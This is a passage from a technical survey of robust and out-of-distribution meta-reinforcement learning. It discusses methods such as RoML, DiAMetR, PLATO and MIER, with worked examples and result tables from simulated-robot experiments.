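On the bridge problem, VariBAD learned to take the short route and occasionally fell. With RoML added, it learned to take the longer route, which raised its CVaR and kept its average return competitive.

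Greenberg and colleagues then ran 18 experiments on simulated robots, 12 with VariBAD as the base learner and six with PEARL. They kept each base learner's settings unchanged and trained 30 times per condition. They measured CVaR at level 0.05 over 1,000 test tasks, which is the average over the worst 50. RoML had the higher CVaR in all 18 experiments, although the gain varied widely.

| Robot and what varied | Base learner | Base learner alone | With RoML |
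|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, body mass | VariBAD | 1072 ± 16 | 1259 ± 19 |
| HalfCheetah, body mass | PEARL | 1115 ± 19 | 1186 ± 34 |
| Humanoid, body mass | VariBAD | 1283 ± 18 | 1378 ± 20 |
| Ant, goal position | VariBAD | −500 ± 9 | −454 ± 8 |
| Ant, mass, head size and damping | VariBAD | 1365 ± 4 | 1368 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah, ten parameters (first set) | PEARL | 1140 ± 33 | 1141 ± 27 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs. The 17% gain in the first row is much larger than this variation, but the last two rows show almost no difference. The average return also rose slightly in five of the 18 experiments, possibly because practising hard tasks helped with the others too.

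CVaR-ML is the algorithm closest to the theorem, but it scored only 38 on HalfCheetah with varying mass, against 1072 for VariBAD alone. It also failed in the other HalfCheetah experiments, even with long training. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that discarding most of each batch leaves too little data per update. These results show that an unbiased gradient does not ensure good performance by itself.

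### A worst case over task distributions

CVaR limits how much more common any single task can become. Ajay and colleagues instead limit the distance between the test distribution and the training distribution p. Their uncertainty set contains every task distribution q whose distance from p is at most ε. If the trainer knows ε, the objective is

min over meta-policies π of max over q with D(p, q) ≤ ε of the average regret of π under q.

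The shifts that the set permits depend on the distance D. Their algorithm uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and, for in-support shifts, reweights 200 training tasks. At ε = 0.4, the largest value they use for these shifts, a single task's share of the total weight can rise from 0.5% to about 35%. CVaR at level 0.05 would cap that share at 10%.

For out-of-support shifts, the algorithm, DiAMetR, must generate new tasks. It first trains an ordinary RL² meta-policy. From the experience collected, it learns a decoder that turns a short code into a reward function or a set of transition rules. An adversary then searches for a distribution of codes on which the meta-policy gets low reward, with a penalty that keeps the distribution within ε of the training codes. Training alternates between updating the adversary and training the meta-policy on the decoded tasks.

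The invented tasks are useful only if the decoder extrapolates well, so Ajay and colleagues build in assumptions to help it. Their reward decoder always produces a single rewarded spot, so a new code can move the spot but cannot add a second one. The transition decoder can only add a constant push, such as wind. A decoder without this structure gave worse results.

Ajay and colleagues do not prove that this training solves the minimax problem. Their theorem concerns a much simpler search problem, which can be solved exactly.

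### The price of breadth on ten doors

In the simplified problem, an agent must find an unknown goal and has one try per episode. It picks a place at random, with fixed probabilities, until it finds the goal, and then returns there in every later episode. It does not remember failed tries, so it may pick the same wrong place repeatedly. If it picks goal g with probability π(g), finding g takes 1/π(g) tries on average, including the successful one.

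Suppose goal g occurs with probability q(g). The best search probabilities π(g) minimize the sum of q(g)/π(g), which makes them proportional to the square root of q(g). An agent that picked each door with probability q(g) would try the rare doors too seldom.

In the ten-door example, suppose that 99% of training tasks have the prize behind doors 1 to 4 and 1% behind doors 5 to 10, spread evenly within each group. The best searcher for this distribution opens each of the first four doors with probability 22.3% and each of the other six with probability 1.8%. It needs an average of 4.5 tries to find a prize in the first group and 55 to find one in the second. If the second group's share of tasks then rises to 30%, the distribution shifts by 0.29 in total variation distance.

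| Searcher | Chance of opening each of doors 1–4 | Chance of opening each of doors 5–10 | Average tries, 1% outside doors 1–4 | Average tries, 30% outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to 1% | 22.3% | 1.8% | 5.0 | 19.6 |
| Tuned to 30% | 13.9% | 7.4% | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10 |

Preparing for the shift adds 2.3 tries per task if the shift doesn't happen and saves 10.5 if it does. The two tuned searchers do equally well when about 6% of tasks are outside the first four doors. Uniform search beats the searcher tuned to 30% only when more than about 45% of tasks are outside those doors, so preparing for every possible shift wastes tries unless the shift is very large.

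Ajay and colleagues prove that the searcher tuned to 30% is the minimax solution here. Under any distribution within 0.29 of training, it averages at most 9.1 tries, and no other searcher of this kind has a better worst case. Their Proposition 4.1 gives the cost of preparing for the wrong shift. Let a be the share of tasks outside the familiar group that the searcher is tuned to, and s the share that actually occurs. With m familiar goals and n others, the searcher needs

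(c + 1/c − 2) · √(s(1 − s)mn)

more tries than the best searcher for s, where c = √[((1 − a)/a) · (s/(1 − s))]. For a = 0.01, s = 0.3, m = 4 and n = 6, the result is 10.5, the difference between 19.6 and 9.1. If a equals s, then c is 1 and the extra cost is zero.

The loss after the shift rises steeply as the training share outside the familiar group shrinks. With a share of 0.01% instead of 1%, the searcher tuned to training would average about 152 tries after the shift to 30%. With a share of zero, it never opens doors 5 to 10 and its expected loss there is unbounded, so even a small amount of training on unusual tasks is much better than none.

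Much of this trade-off comes from the agent's lack of memory. An agent that remembers failures can try doors 1 to 4 first and then the rest. It averages 2.55 tries when 1% of tasks are outside the first four doors and 4.0 when 30% are. No other search order does better as long as fewer than 60% of tasks are outside, so in this range the agent can cover all ten doors without losing performance. Even without training on doors 5 to 10, it would find the prize if it moved on to untried doors after four failures, but a meta-policy trained only on the first four doors has not been taught to do this. The proposition therefore applies to memoryless searchers, whereas DiAMetR trains recurrent networks, which have memory.

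### When the size of the shift is unknown

A trainer seldom knows ε, so Ajay and colleagues train a population of nine meta-policies, with ε ranging from 0 to 0.8 for out-of-support shifts. At test time, they treat each meta-policy as one arm of a bandit and use Thompson sampling to pick which one to run on each new task, based on the returns so far.

In the ten-door example, gaps between members would do little harm in a population tuned to shares of 1%, 11%, 21% and so on. If the true share is 5%, the member tuned to 11% averages 6.4 tries, compared with 6.2 for the ideal searcher.

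The selection needs many test tasks from the same shifted distribution, so a robot that faces a single unfamiliar task cannot use it. Ajay and colleagues allow 250 meta-episodes, each consisting of one or two episodes on one task. Thompson sampling is proven to settle eventually on the best member of the population, but not necessarily within 250 trials. If nine policies share the trials equally, each gets about 28, and an observed success rate then has a standard error of up to 9 or 10 percentage points. The best member may also be poor if none of the invented training tasks resembled the test tasks.

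In the experiments, simulated robots had to find a hidden target, push a block to a hidden target, or steer through an unknown wind. In the out-of-support experiment, the target-finding robots trained with targets up to 0.5 away and were tested with targets on rings further out, up to 0.7. RL², VariBAD and HyperX, a method that rewards novelty to improve exploration during training, received the same 250 meta-episodes for fine-tuning. DiAMetR matched or beat all three on every test distribution, and its lead grew as the test distribution moved further from the training distribution. Fine-tuning hardly changed the other methods' performance.

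These rings contain no training tasks. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, in the direction that Ajay and colleagues use, is infinite when measured directly on the tasks, so no finite ε includes them. The algorithm instead measures the divergence between distributions of codes, where it stays finite. The good results are therefore evidence that training on invented tasks helps, but they don't test the minimax guarantee.

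In other experiments, choosing a meta-policy from the population worked better than fixing a middle value of ε in advance, and the meta-policy with the largest ε did worse when the shift was small. But a single middle value did just as well when the reward at every step reflected the robot's distance from the target, because the robot then had less need to search.

The best population depends on the kind of shift as well as its size. In one variant, Ajay and colleagues trained each meta-policy on its own ring of targets instead of on ever larger discs. This variant succeeded almost every time on test rings and beat the original there. On test discs that included the training region, it did no better than plain RL².

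### Later comparisons

These experiments all date from 2020 to 2023 and use small simulated problems and the base learners of that time. Later work has concentrated on finding hard tasks more efficiently and has reported more modest gains.

*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) compares MAML with three robust variants on a point robot that must reach a goal. The average return was −21.1 for MAML and −19.2 for the best variant. The robust objective was meant to improve the tail, but CVaR over the worst half of the tasks improved less than the average did, from −29.2 to −28.4. That gain is smaller than the reported variation of 1.37 for MAML, and with four runs per method it could be due to chance.

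Measuring how hard a task is requires running the policy on it. Model predictive task sampling avoids most of these runs by training a second model to predict the loss on each task from the results of earlier rounds. It can then screen many candidates and run only those predicted to be hardest. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast and Robust* that with a large pool of candidates, the selected tasks tend to cluster in one part of the family, leaving the rest untrained. Their method therefore also rewards variety within the batch. It screens up to 64 candidates for every task it uses, so without this reward it would train on roughly the hardest 1.6%. They report better robustness than earlier methods in both meta-reinforcement learning and domain randomization.

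Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, point out that these predictions are always one step out of date. The model learns from losses under the current policy, but the policy changes before it trains on the selected tasks. A task that was hardest before the update may no longer be hardest after it. They prove that the average prediction error is at most

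√(approximation error + sampling error) + LηG,

where η is the learning rate, G limits the size of the policy's gradient, and L measures how sharply losses react to changes in the policy. More data cannot remove the last term. The sampling error is also large for small batches. With 20 tasks and 95% confidence, it alone makes the bound at least 78% of the largest possible loss.

Their remedy is to train the predictor on pairs of consecutive rounds, so that it learns to forecast the next loss from the latest results. If the forecasts capture how losses are changing, the term LηG is replaced by one proportional to η², which is much smaller at low learning rates. The theorem assumes that the forecasts do this and does not bound their error. Both results concern predictions of difficulty, so they do not bound the return of the trained meta-policy. Wen and colleagues report consistent gains in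 robust meta-reinforcement learning. They compare against training on the CVaR tail, among other methods, but not against AdMRL or DiAMetR.

*RobustRLlib* makes a broader comparison outside meta-learning, testing 14 robust and six standard reinforcement learning algorithms under 220 kinds and degrees of disturbance. Scores are normalized so that 100 is a fixed reference return for each task. From the mildest shifts to the strongest, both groups' scores fell, and the robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1. Algorithms did not reliably do best under the type of shift they were designed for.

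## Test tasks beyond the training range of the same family

A simulated robot trained on target speeds from 1.1 to 3.0 may later get a target of 3.8. The parameter's meaning and the reward formula stay the same, but the training distribution gives no information about such a task. Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how tasks change with the parameter.

### A code the policy has never acted on

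Much recent work on agents like PEARL improves the encoder, the network that infers the task code, so that the code reflects only the task. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a better encoder isn't enough for extrapolation. Even if the encoder gives a speed of 3.8 the correct code, the policy has only received codes for speeds up to 3.0, and nothing in training determines what it does with the new one. An encoder that packs the training codes more tightly can leave the new code even further outside the region they cover.

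The method, PLATO, trains the policy on codes outside the training range. It works offline, meaning the agent learns only from fixed recordings. At test time, the agent infers a code from a batch of transitions and acts on it without further training.

In the experiments, those transitions were recorded from an agent as it learned the test task, which makes inference easier than it would be in practice. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares using recorded transitions with having the method collect its own. On a navigation problem with rare rewards, FOCAL, an earlier offline method, scored 28 with recorded transitions and 5 when it had to collect its own.

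### How PLATO trains outside the range

After a warm-up period, each training step works as follows:

1. Infer a code z for each training task in the batch.
2. Find the centre of these codes and push each one away from it:

   z′ = z + α · σ · (d/d̄)² · n.

Here d is the distance from z to the centre, d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances, n is a vector of length 1 pointing outward, and α sets the reach.
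3. Start from a recorded state and let the policy act for two to five imagined steps as if z′ were the task. Each next state is the average prediction of ten learned models.
4. Weight each step by 1/(1 + λu), where u is the variance of the ten predictions and λ sets the strength of the discount.
5. Update the policy on the recorded transitions and the weighted imagined ones.
6. Update the critic, the network that estimates future reward, on recorded transitions only.

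Suppose d̄ is 1, σ is 0.2 and α is 1.5. A code at the mean distance moves by 0.3, and one at distance 1.5 moves by 0.675, so the push mainly extends the edge of the training range.

Step 6 keeps model errors out of the critic. The critic's estimates build on its earlier ones, so errors can compound. Jeong and colleagues prove that mixing imagined data into the critic's training can, in the worst case, cause a bias proportional to the model error.

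However, step 5 relies on the critic's estimates at z′, and the critic has never trained on z′ either. The models' predicted rewards affect only the weight. When tasks differ only in target speed, the policy can therefore learn to run faster only if the critic extrapolates correctly. The weight doesn't reflect the critic's errors, because it measures disagreement among the models.

### Returns inside and outside the range

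Jeong and colleagues tested PLATO on eight task families in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each family has 20 training tasks and ten test tasks from the extremes of the range. In the speed family, the test tasks have target speeds of 0.1 to 0.5 or 3.6 to 4.0. In the mass and friction families, the training tasks use 0.66 to 1.52 times the normal value, and the test tasks use 0.44 to 0.53 or 1.95 to 2.25 times. The table compares PLATO with the best of five earlier offline methods in each column, with standard deviations over five training runs.

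| Task family | Out of support: best earlier | Out of support: PLATO | In distribution: best earlier | In distribution: PLATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 68 ± 58 | 139 ± 25 | 605 ± 34 | 617 ± 29 |
| Ant, goal position | −480 ± 30 | −472 ± 20 | −207 ± 11 | −215 ± 10 |
| HalfCheetah, speed | −188 ± 14 | −179 ± 11 | −64 ± 4 | −61 ± 11 |
| Humanoid, direction | 687 ± 58 | 806 ± 97 | 688 ± 74 | 858 ± 43 |
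| Hopper, mass | 494 ± 59 | 508 ± 26 | 556 ± 31 | 584 ± 12 |
| Hopper, friction | 366 ± 31 | 369 ± 29 | 584 ± 15 | 526 ± 42 |
| Walker, mass | 366 ± 27 | 401 ± 54 | 373 ± 42 | 507 ± 53 |
| Walker, friction | 454 ± 74 | 649 ± 27 | 513 ± 65 | 682 ± 18 |

PLATO has the highest average out-of-support return in every family. Its lead is larger than its own standard deviation in the two direction families and in Walker with varying friction, but smaller in the other five.

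Some of the larger gains aren't specific to extrapolation. CSRO, one of the five earlier methods, uses the same encoder objective as PLATO but never trains on pushed codes. PLATO beats it on Walker with varying friction by 288 out of support and 296 in distribution, and on Humanoid by 182 and 226. PLATO seems to be a better learner on these families overall. The evidence that it helps with extrapolation in particular is stronger on Ant with varying direction, where the gain is 156 out of support and 70 in distribution. But PLATO's return on Ant still falls from 617 to 139 when the test tasks are outside the training range.

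In the speed family, the reward at each step is the negative of the difference between actual and target speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The test targets lie 0.8 outside the training range on average, so a robot that perfectly held the nearest training speed would score about −160 over 200 steps, before the effort penalty. PLATO scores −179, which is no better. The comparison is rough, because Jeong and colleagues report normalized returns and a real run also loses reward while the robot gets up to speed.

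### Whether outward is the right direction

PLATO's geometric assumption is that out-of-support codes lie farther from the training centre, on average, than training codes do. Jeong and colleagues checked this on four families by comparing the two average distances. The ratio of out-of-support to training distance was 1.24 for HalfCheetah speed, 1.19 for Ant goals and 1.08 for Ant directions, but only 0.87 for Walker mass, which did not confirm the assumption. PLATO still had the best average on Walker mass, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to the weight, since it depends on model disagreement, not distance. But PLATO's lead on this family is larger in distribution (134) than out of support (35), so general improvement could also explain the lead.

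Even if the test codes are farther from the training centre, pushing the training codes outward also doesn't necessarily lead to them. In the Ant direction family, the training directions cover the rear half of a circle and the test directions lie around straight ahead. If the codes also formed a circle, the test codes would be more than twice as far from the training centre as the training codes, and the assumption would hold easily. But pushing any training code outward would move it away from the code for straight ahead.

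A random direction did worse than the outward one on five of the six task families tested and better on the Humanoid. Removing the weight lowered returns on all six, as did training the critic on imagined data. The losses were largest where mass or friction varied.

The benefit of the weight is hard to explain, because the measured disagreement between the models is so small that the weight barely differs from 1. For HalfCheetah, the disagreement u averages 0.0032 on out-of-support tasks and λ is 2.5, which gives a weight of 0.992. For Hopper friction, the weight is 0.996. These figures use recorded data from the end of training, and the models may disagree far more along imagined steps. But for HalfCheetah, u would have to be 125 times larger to reduce the weight to one half.

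Jeong and colleagues also made the assumption false by training the Ant on distant goals and testing it on nearer ones. A random direction then worked better than the outward one, and PLATO did about as well as CSRO. Model disagreement did not reveal the problem, because it rose towards the outside but stayed flat towards the inside. So someone who knows the task family has to rule out this case in advance.

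### What Proposition 2 promises

Jeong and colleagues' Proposition 2 is a smoothness bound. For a policy π, a training task and a test task,

|J(π, test) − J(π, training)| ≤ L · (distance between the two codes),

where J is the return and L is the fastest rate at which π's return changes with the code. If a pushed code lands on the test code, the distance is at most about α · σ · (d_max/d̄)², where d_max is the largest distance of any training code from the centre.

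L has to hold outside the training range, where there is no data to estimate it. For example, if the code is the target speed and we ignore the effort penalty, a policy that matches every target up to 3.0 but never runs faster has a return of 0 on every training task. L estimated from any amount of training data is then also 0, so the bound predicts no loss at a target of 4.0. The policy actually loses 1 per step at that target, or 200 over a run, so the true L is 200 per unit of speed.

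Even a correct L doesn't limit regret, because the bound only limits how much one policy's return can differ between two tasks. Suppose two actions give rewards of 10 and 0 in the training task but 10 and 100 in the test task. A policy that always takes the first action gets 10 in both tasks. The difference is zero, which satisfies the bound, but the policy's regret on the test task is 90.

The proposition also doesn't depend on training at pushed codes, since it holds for any policy with the same L. A larger α extends the bound to more test tasks but loosens it, because the right-hand side grows with α. The proposition doesn't show whether PLATO's training lowers L.

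Distance between codes may also be a poor guide to difficulty. Across the 30 Ant direction tasks, distance from the training centre had almost no rank correlation (−0.02) with CSRO's shortfall from an expert, while model disagreement had a correlation of 0.55.

### What it takes to bound regret

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, supply the missing piece. For a fixed set of policies, let D(a → b) be the most that any of them loses when it moves from task a to task b. Then

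regret in the test ≤ regret in training + D(training → test) + D(test → training),

where regret is relative to the best policy in the set. The last term limits how much better some other policy could do in the test task. In the example with two actions, the right-hand side is 0 + 0 + 100, which covers the true regret of 90. But measuring the last term requires the test returns of policies that the agent has never run there.

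A smooth model can replace those measurements. Suppose that when the parameter changes by one unit, rewards change by at most L_r and next-state probabilities by at most L_p in total. Cho and colleagues show that the discounted return of any fixed policy then changes by at most

L_r/(1 − γ) + γ · L_p · R/(1 − γ)²

per unit, where R is the largest reward and γ the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the second term is 9,900 · L_p. Regret involves a change in each direction, so the bound exceeds the maximum return of 100 once the next-state probabilities shift by a total of about 0.005.

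The speed family is much easier, because only the reward changes and its formula is known. If the agent treats a target of 3.6 as 3.0, it behaves exactly as it did in training, so its return over 200 steps differs by at most 120 from its return at 3.0. If the policy receives the new code instead, its behaviour may change abruptly and the guarantee no longer applies. Using the nearest familiar code is therefore safer in theory, but it gives up any chance of reaching the new speed.

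The theorem by Chapman and colleagues, described earlier, covers policies that receive the new parameter. It bounds regret because its error estimate must hold for every sufficiently smooth policy, including a nearly optimal one for the test task, but it requires the agent to know how rewards and transitions change with the parameter. An exact calculation on a small grid world confirmed that the error grows with the square of the distance. In Chapman and colleagues' own speed experiment, which trained on a single target speed, the method did nearly as well at speeds between 0 and 2 as it did at the target. Above 2.6, ordinary training without the converted data did best.

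### When the information-theoretic bounds become empty

Liu's bounds cover both a general mismatch between the training and test distributions and testing on a subset of the training tasks. The subset result doesn't apply to extrapolation, since test speeds of 3.6 to 4.0 lie outside the training range of 1.1 to 3.0.

The mismatch bound does formally apply. Its term for the shift, as described earlier, is √(2·KL) times the maximum return. Liu breaks the divergence KL into parts:

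KL ≤ KL(starting states) + (H + 1) · max [KL(next states) + KL(rewards)],

where the maximum is over all states and actions, and H + 1 is the number of steps. This shows which part of the task has changed, whereas the total variation distance that Simchowitz and colleagues use lumps everything together. In this form, the divergence can stay finite for a new task, provided every outcome that was possible in training remains possible in the test.

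Suppose a floor's slip probability is 0.3 in training and 0.4 in the test, and a run has 21 steps. The divergence is 0.0216 per step and 0.45 in total, so the mismatch term allows a loss of 95% of the maximum return. At a slip probability of 0.6 in the test, it allows 278%, so it no longer limits the loss.

The bound guarantees nothing when tasks differ in target speed, even slightly. The reward is a deterministic function of speed, so targets of 3.0 and 3.01 are certain to give different rewards, which makes the divergence infinite. Liu acknowledges that the divergence can be unbounded and offers the subset result as a workaround, but that result doesn't cover new speeds.

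Liu also uses the gap between training and test returns to bound how far the learned meta-policy falls short of the best one for the test distribution. This bound is closer to a regret bound than Proposition 2 is, but it is equally vacuous when the mismatch term is infinite.

### Training on virtual tasks

Like DiAMetR, which uses an adversary, PLATO generates new tasks for training. An earlier method, latent dynamics mixture (LDM), does this by combining the codes of M training tasks. It draws random positive weights that sum to 1, multiplies them by a number β, and subtracts (β − 1)/M from each. The new weights still sum to 1, but when β is above 1 some can be negative, which places the new code outside the range of the training codes. For two tasks with target speeds of 1 and 3 and β = 2, the mixtures correspond to speeds from 0 to 4 if the codes lie on a line in order of speed.

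LDM generates only rewards for its virtual tasks, while *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (TAVT) also generates next states. TAVT trains the encoder so that distances between task codes match differences in the tasks' rewards and transitions, and so that encoding a virtual task's data recovers the code that produced it. But the predicted next states were unreliable. When body mass varied, the best results came from mixing 10% of the predicted next state with 90% of the recorded one, so the virtual tasks mostly kept the training physics.

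Most of TAVT's "out-of-distribution" tests require interpolation. In HalfCheetah, for example, the training speeds are 0 to 0.5 and 3.0 to 3.5, and the test speeds lie between those ranges. Two experiments with a simulated robot arm test extrapolation, with training goals in an inner region and test goals outside it.

| Success rate on outer goals | VariBAD | LDM | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.82 ± 0.11 | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
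| Pushing | 0.65 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |

LDM builds on VariBAD and adds virtual tasks, yet the two score about the same here, so adding virtual tasks is not enough by itself to improve extrapolation. TAVT does clearly better than both, but it differs from them in many ways. The experiments that removed its components one at a time used only interpolation tasks, so they don't show which component helps with extrapolation.

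Qian and colleagues' method, MetaSTAR, uses imagined data to extend known training tasks rather than to create new ones. Its learned model processes real experience from a training task and continues from there. MetaSTAR also trains its critic on these imagined steps, with a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions the recordings don't support. In PLATO, imagined data harmed the critic, but the two results are compatible because PLATO's models have to predict at codes they never trained on. On goals outside the training distribution, MetaSTAR's return fell from 269 to 59 on Ant directions and from 36 to 7 on the navigation problem with rare rewards. The best earlier methods scored 0 and 10 on the same tests.

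Over three training runs in its own arm experiment, PLATO succeeded in 53% of attempts on goals just outside the training region, compared with 43% for the best earlier method. These figures aren't comparable with TAVT's, because TAVT could interact with its training tasks. At the corners of the workspace, about 1.9 times as far out as the training goals, no method in Jeong and colleagues' comparison succeeded in more than 10% of attempts.

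## Test tasks of a different kind from the training tasks

A robot arm that has learned to open drawers, press buttons and push blocks may next have to lock a door. The arm has the same joints and sensors, but it needs a new sequence of actions to earn a reward. Changing a parameter can't turn any of the training tasks into door locking, so there is no distance between them to measure, and the smoothness assumptions behind methods like PLATO don't help.

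### Why fast adaptation to every task is impossible

Suppose an agent must enter the right four-digit code on a keypad, and a failed try rules out only the code just entered. As with the ten doors, the search order doesn't change the average over all tasks. An agent that never repeats a code makes 4,999.5 failed tries on average, however it learned its order, and repeating codes raises that average.

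Training changes only the order in which the agent tries codes. If 100 codes occurred in training, an agent that tries those first averages 49.5 failed tries on them and 5,049.5 on the other 9,900. This makes familiar tasks about 100 times faster but adds 50 tries, on average, to each unfamiliar one. No method of training can make all 10,000 fast. Most real tasks give more feedback than a keypad does, but a guarantee for arbitrary tasks must also hold for keypads.

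A learner can still be consistent, meaning that it approaches the best policy on any task if it gets enough data. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms are consistent when the numbers of states and actions are finite and the agent can always return to every state. But the guarantee is only the square-root regret of ordinary learning, no better than for an agent without meta-training. Beck and colleagues write that adapting to a task outside the training support may take thousands of episodes or more.

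If the agent can restart, making it consistent takes few extra episodes. It can follow its meta-policy for the first 20 episodes and, if the return is poor, start an ordinary learning algorithm from scratch. If that algorithm needs 10,000 episodes, the failed attempt adds only 0.2% more. The agent does need a way to recognize a poor return, and it must avoid doing permanent damage in the first 20 episodes.

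### Gradient steps and fixed memories

MAML adapts by gradient steps from a learned starting point φ₀ for the policy's parameters, and RL² by updating its memory. In a new task, a MAML agent collects some episodes with the starting policy, estimates how its return J would change with the parameters, and takes a step uphill:

φ₁ = φ₀ + α∇J(φ₀),

where α is the step size. Training adjusts φ₀ to increase the return of φ₁. RL² keeps its weights fixed at test time, as does a transformer that reads the agent's history.

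On familiar tasks, agents with memory do better. With four equally likely doors, an agent that remembers its failures averages 1.5 failed tries before its first success, as calculated earlier. MAML's starting policy has no memory, so the best it can do is pick a door at random each time, which averages three failed tries. Beck and colleagues also point out that MAML can update only after complete episodes, whereas RL² can change its behaviour after any step.

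On unfamiliar tasks, an agent with fixed weights may never succeed. As noted earlier, training on doors 1 to 4 doesn't teach an agent what to do after four failures. If its fixed weights send it back to door 1 each time, more episodes won't help. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument against learned adaptation in general and recommends gradient descent because it is a well-defined learning process on any task.

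### What gradient descent guarantees

The claim that gradient adaptation is consistent rests on a standard inequality. If the slope of J changes at a rate of at most L, and the step size α is at most 1/L, then

J(φ + α∇J) ≥ J(φ) + (α/2)‖∇J‖².

Each step therefore improves the return on any task, whether or not it resembles the training tasks, unless the slope is zero. This assumes that the agent knows the exact slope, but in practice it must estimate the slope from a limited number of episodes. The agent also has to keep taking steps, whereas MAML optimizes the starting point for the return after only one or a few.

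Even with exact gradients, the process may end at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a very different policy would do better. The guarantee is therefore weaker than consistency as defined above. Beck and colleagues say that MAML can learn a policy for any task "under specific conditions".

The starting point can also make progress extremely slow. Suppose the policy gives each of the ten doors a score θᵢ and opens door i with probability pᵢ proportional to exp(θᵢ). After opening door i and receiving reward r, a basic policy-gradient step adds αr(1 − pᵢ) to that door's score and subtracts αrpⱼ from the score of every other door j. If the reward is zero, the scores don't change.

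Training on doors 1 to 4 does not reward the policy for opening the others. Suppose the trained policy opens door 7 with a probability of one in a million and each of the first four with a probability of about a quarter. If the prize is now behind door 7, the agent needs a million tries on average to find it once, and learns nothing from the failures. With α = 1, the first success raises the probability of door 7 only about 3.5 times, so the second takes nearly 290,000 more tries on average. An untrained policy that opens all ten doors equally often would find the prize in ten tries on average.

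The slope is never exactly zero in this example, so the guarantee holds, but the guaranteed improvement from the first step is less than a trillionth. A simple remedy is to make the agent pick a door at random in 5% of episodes. It then finds door 7 after about 200 episodes. This works less well when a task requires a long sequence of correct actions. If each of ten steps has four options and only one sequence earns a reward, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes.

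### MIER: adapting a model first

Mendonca and colleagues' method, MIER, applies gradient descent to a model of the task instead of directly to the policy. This helps because a model can learn from every transition, including those with no reward. If the agent opens door 1 and finds nothing, the model can learn that door 1 has no reward, while the basic policy-gradient step learns nothing.

The model predicts the next state s′ and reward r from the current state s, the action a and a short list of numbers φ, called the context. Its network weights θ are shared by all tasks. The policy also receives φ. In a new task, MIER works as follows:

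1. Collect 200 or 400 steps of experience with the meta-trained policy.
2. Adjust the context by gradient descent so that the model predicts this experience better:

   φ ← φ − α∇_φ[−log p(s′, r | s, a; θ, φ)].

3. In some experiments, adjust the weights θ as well.
4. Check the model on the 20% of the new data that it didn't train on, and continue only if the error is small enough.
5. Take states stored from the training tasks, let the policy choose actions in them, and use the model to fill in the next states and rewards. This is experience relabelling.
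6. Train the policy on this relabelled experience, with a small share of real data, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

When tasks differ only in their rewards, step 5 keeps the stored actions and next states and replaces only the reward. Suppose a simulated cheetah ran at 1.4 metres per second when its target was 1.0. Ignoring the penalty for effort, its reward was −0.4. If the new target is 2.8, a correct model changes the reward to −1.4.

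Mendonca and colleagues acknowledge that steps 1 and 2 alone are not consistent. The policy has never acted on the new context, a problem PLATO also faces with new codes. Relabelling addresses this by continuing to train the policy. The model predicts only one step ahead from each stored state, so its errors don't build up over a long simulated run.

The complete method is still not consistent in practice. In three of the five main tests, MIER skipped step 3 and adapted only the context, a set of five numbers. A model with fixed weights can't represent every possible task with five numbers, however much data it gets. The procedure also collects new experience only once, before the policy has adapted, so if the meta-trained policy never opens door 7, the model gets no evidence about what is behind it.

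All the tests extrapolated within a task family. In the harder speed test, the cheetah trained on targets from 0 to 1.5 metres per second and was tested on targets from 2.5 to 3. A four-legged robot trained on three quarters of all directions and had to run in the remaining quarter. In two other tests, the controls of some joints worked in reverse, and one joint was reversed only at test time. Reversing a joint changes the dynamics more abruptly than a new target speed does, but a yes-or-no parameter for each joint still describes every task.

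MIER outperformed the earlier methods on the harder speed test, the direction test and both reversed-joint tests, and relabelling contributed to the gains. Every method did worse as test tasks moved further from the training range. These results, from three training runs per method, are reasonable evidence that adapting a model helps within a task family, but they don't show that MIER could learn a new kind of task.

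### New parameters and new task types

Another approach is to train on so many kinds of task that few are new at test time. Testing this requires a benchmark that separates new parameters from new task types, such as Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parametric variation, such as a new position for the goal or an object, from task variation, such as pushing an object after training on picking one up.

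ML1 uses a single task type and tests on new goals. ML10 and ML45 train on 10 and 45 task types, respectively, and each tests on five others. Every task uses the same arm, four action dimensions and 39-number observation format, so even the new types share a great deal with the training tasks. In all the meta-learning tests, the agent can't see the goal's position and has to infer it from rewards.

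McLean and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark because undocumented changes to its reward functions over the years had made published scores impossible to compare. They then ran MAML and RL² ten times each and measured success after ten episodes of adaptation. They describe the success rates of both methods on the five new types as modest. They found no statistically significant difference between the two with the current rewards, so any long-run advantage of MAML did not show up after ten episodes.

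Training on more types of task didn't help either, as MAML did about equally well on new types after training on 10, 25 or 45. Broad training might still work, since 45 types is a small number and MAML is an old method.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that most methods do well on their original Meta-World task and worse on unseen ones. Its own method, which describes tasks as subtasks, each with a verb and a noun, lost the least performance. Removing these descriptions significantly lowered performance on unseen tasks. The agent may therefore need information about what a new task has in common with the old ones, not just training on more tasks.

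### When an unseen task is not a new kind of task

Many papers report success on "unseen" tasks that differ from the training tasks only in a numerical value. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "unseen ID" (in-distribution) tasks from "structural OOD" (out-of-distribution) tasks. In the unseen ID tests, simulated robots train on target speeds between 0.5 and 2 times a reference value, then are tested on new speeds from the same range.

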